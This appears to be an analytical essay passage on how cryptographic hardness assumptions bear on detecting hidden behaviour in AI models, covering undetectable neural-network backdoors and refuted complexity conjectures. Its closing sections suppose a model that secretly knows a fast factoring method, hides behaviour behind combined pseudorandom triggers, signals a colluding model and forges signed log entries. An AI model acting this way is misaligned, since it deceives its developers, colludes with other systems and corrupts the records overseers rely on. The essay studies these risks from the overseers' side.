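Lattice problems are the main basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and their hardness depends on how accurate the answer has to be. Hirahara and Nanashima summarise what is known about estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in an n-dimensional lattice. Estimating it to within a constant factor is NP-hard. For factors of about √(n/log n) or more, the problem is unlikely to be NP-hard, because a short interactive proof can show that a lattice has no very short vector. Polynomial-time algorithms are known only for factors of around 2^(n log log n/log n). For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, the last two factors are about 10 and more than 2^300.

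Lattice cryptography works in the wide range between them, with factors such as n or n^1.5, so it could be broken even if P ≠ NP. But it only needs the hardest lattices of a given size to be hard.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that a trainer can plant a backdoor that even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly detect from the weights. The result applies to deep networks with a fixed random first layer and certain other restrictions. Only the assumed hardness of lattice problems stops others from exploiting the backdoor. To support that assumption, they cite the scrutiny these problems received when cryptographers chose new standards to resist quantum computers. They also note that neural networks have not broken any standardised cryptographic scheme.

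Obfuscation is the least practical of these tools. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the assumptions behind indistinguishability obfuscation well founded but describe the existing constructions as far from practical. The theorem that no efficient defender can protect polynomial-size circuits depends on obfuscation, as do the backdoors hidden in obfuscated networks. Both results could be correct even if the obfuscation they require takes more computation than any system has.

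Obfuscation of this kind also hides nothing without one-way functions. If P = NP, one could obfuscate any program perfectly by replacing it with the alphabetically first program of the same length that computes the same function, because equivalent programs of equal length would then become identical. But an observer could find the secrets in the result as easily as in the original, so Christiano and colleagues also assume one-way functions.

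### AI-found results against hardness conjectures

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams in October 2026, refutes two hardness conjectures that specialists had long relied on. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Theorists had conjectured that the exponent in its running time could not fall below 2, but the paper lowers it to 1.9992. The second problem, APSP, is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, and the paper lowers its exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

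For a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves less than 2% of the steps, even if we ignore constant factors. An efficient observer could already solve both problems, so no proof about pseudorandom functions depends on their being hard. But the result affects arguments about polynomial gaps between a system and its observer, where the exact exponent may determine which is ahead.

AI systems have also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which led Aaronson to lower his confidence in P ≠ NP. This result is closer to cryptography, but it doesn't remove the barrier either. It means that for any constant c above 1, some algorithm solves a standard NP-complete problem with N variables in fewer than c^N steps once N is large enough. Suppose an observer uses such an algorithm to find the 128-bit key of a function whose circuit has 50,000 gates. The search becomes a problem with at least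 50,000 variables, roughly one per gate. If the algorithm took 2^(N/log₂ N) steps, the observer would need about 2^3,200 steps, whereas trying every key takes only 2^128. The refutation doesn't automatically invalidate results that assume lattice problems are exponentially hard, because translating a lattice problem into this form can also add many variables, but those results deserve less confidence than before.

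These refutations are weak evidence against one-way functions. A conjecture about an exact exponent fails if anyone finds even a tiny improvement, while the assumption that one-way functions exist fails only if every candidate has an efficient inverter. But specialists had believed the refuted conjectures partly because nobody had found a better algorithm despite decades of trying. Much of the evidence that factoring, noisy parities and lattice problems are hard is also that people have tried and failed to find efficient algorithms, and an AI system may try approaches that people have not.

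### When the system knows more than its observer

The theorems concern whether an efficient attack exists, but an observer can only use an attack that it knows. Complexity theorists can ignore this difference because of Levin's method. It runs all programs side by side, gives more time to the shorter ones, and checks every answer they propose. If some program of 10,000 bits inverts a function quickly, Levin's method inverts it too and takes at most about 2^10,000 times as long. That factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so the method still counts as efficient in theory, though it is far too slow for a developer to use.

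Suppose a model has discovered a fast way to factor large numbers and its developers have not. The developers still cannot predict functions based on factoring, so the model can use those functions to hide behaviour as well as before. It could also factor RSA-2048 and pass the factors to another model that was set to act on receiving them. If the developers protect their logs with RSA signatures, the model could forge entries, and the developers would not know that the signatures were insecure.

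If the developers learn of the method first, they can test triggers based on factoring before anybody uses them, and they can use stored records to work out rules they could not predict at the time. A model could therefore stay hidden for years only if the hardness assumption it relies on held that long.

The more capable system would not have to know which assumption holds, however. It could take one pseudorandom function based on factoring, another based on lattices and a third based on noisy parities, give each its own key, and output 1 when an odd number of them output 1. The combination is secure if at least one of the three is, because an observer who could predict it could choose the keys for the other two, cancel out their outputs and so break the secure one. The combined circuit is only about as large as the three functions' circuits put together.

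Better knowledge of cryptography would therefore help a model more in attacking its developers' safeguards than in hiding its own behaviour. Developers can use their own models to look for attacks before anyone exploits them. If a model reports a fast factoring method, they can test it on a number whose factors they have kept secret, but they have no comparable way to check a model's claim that it found nothing.
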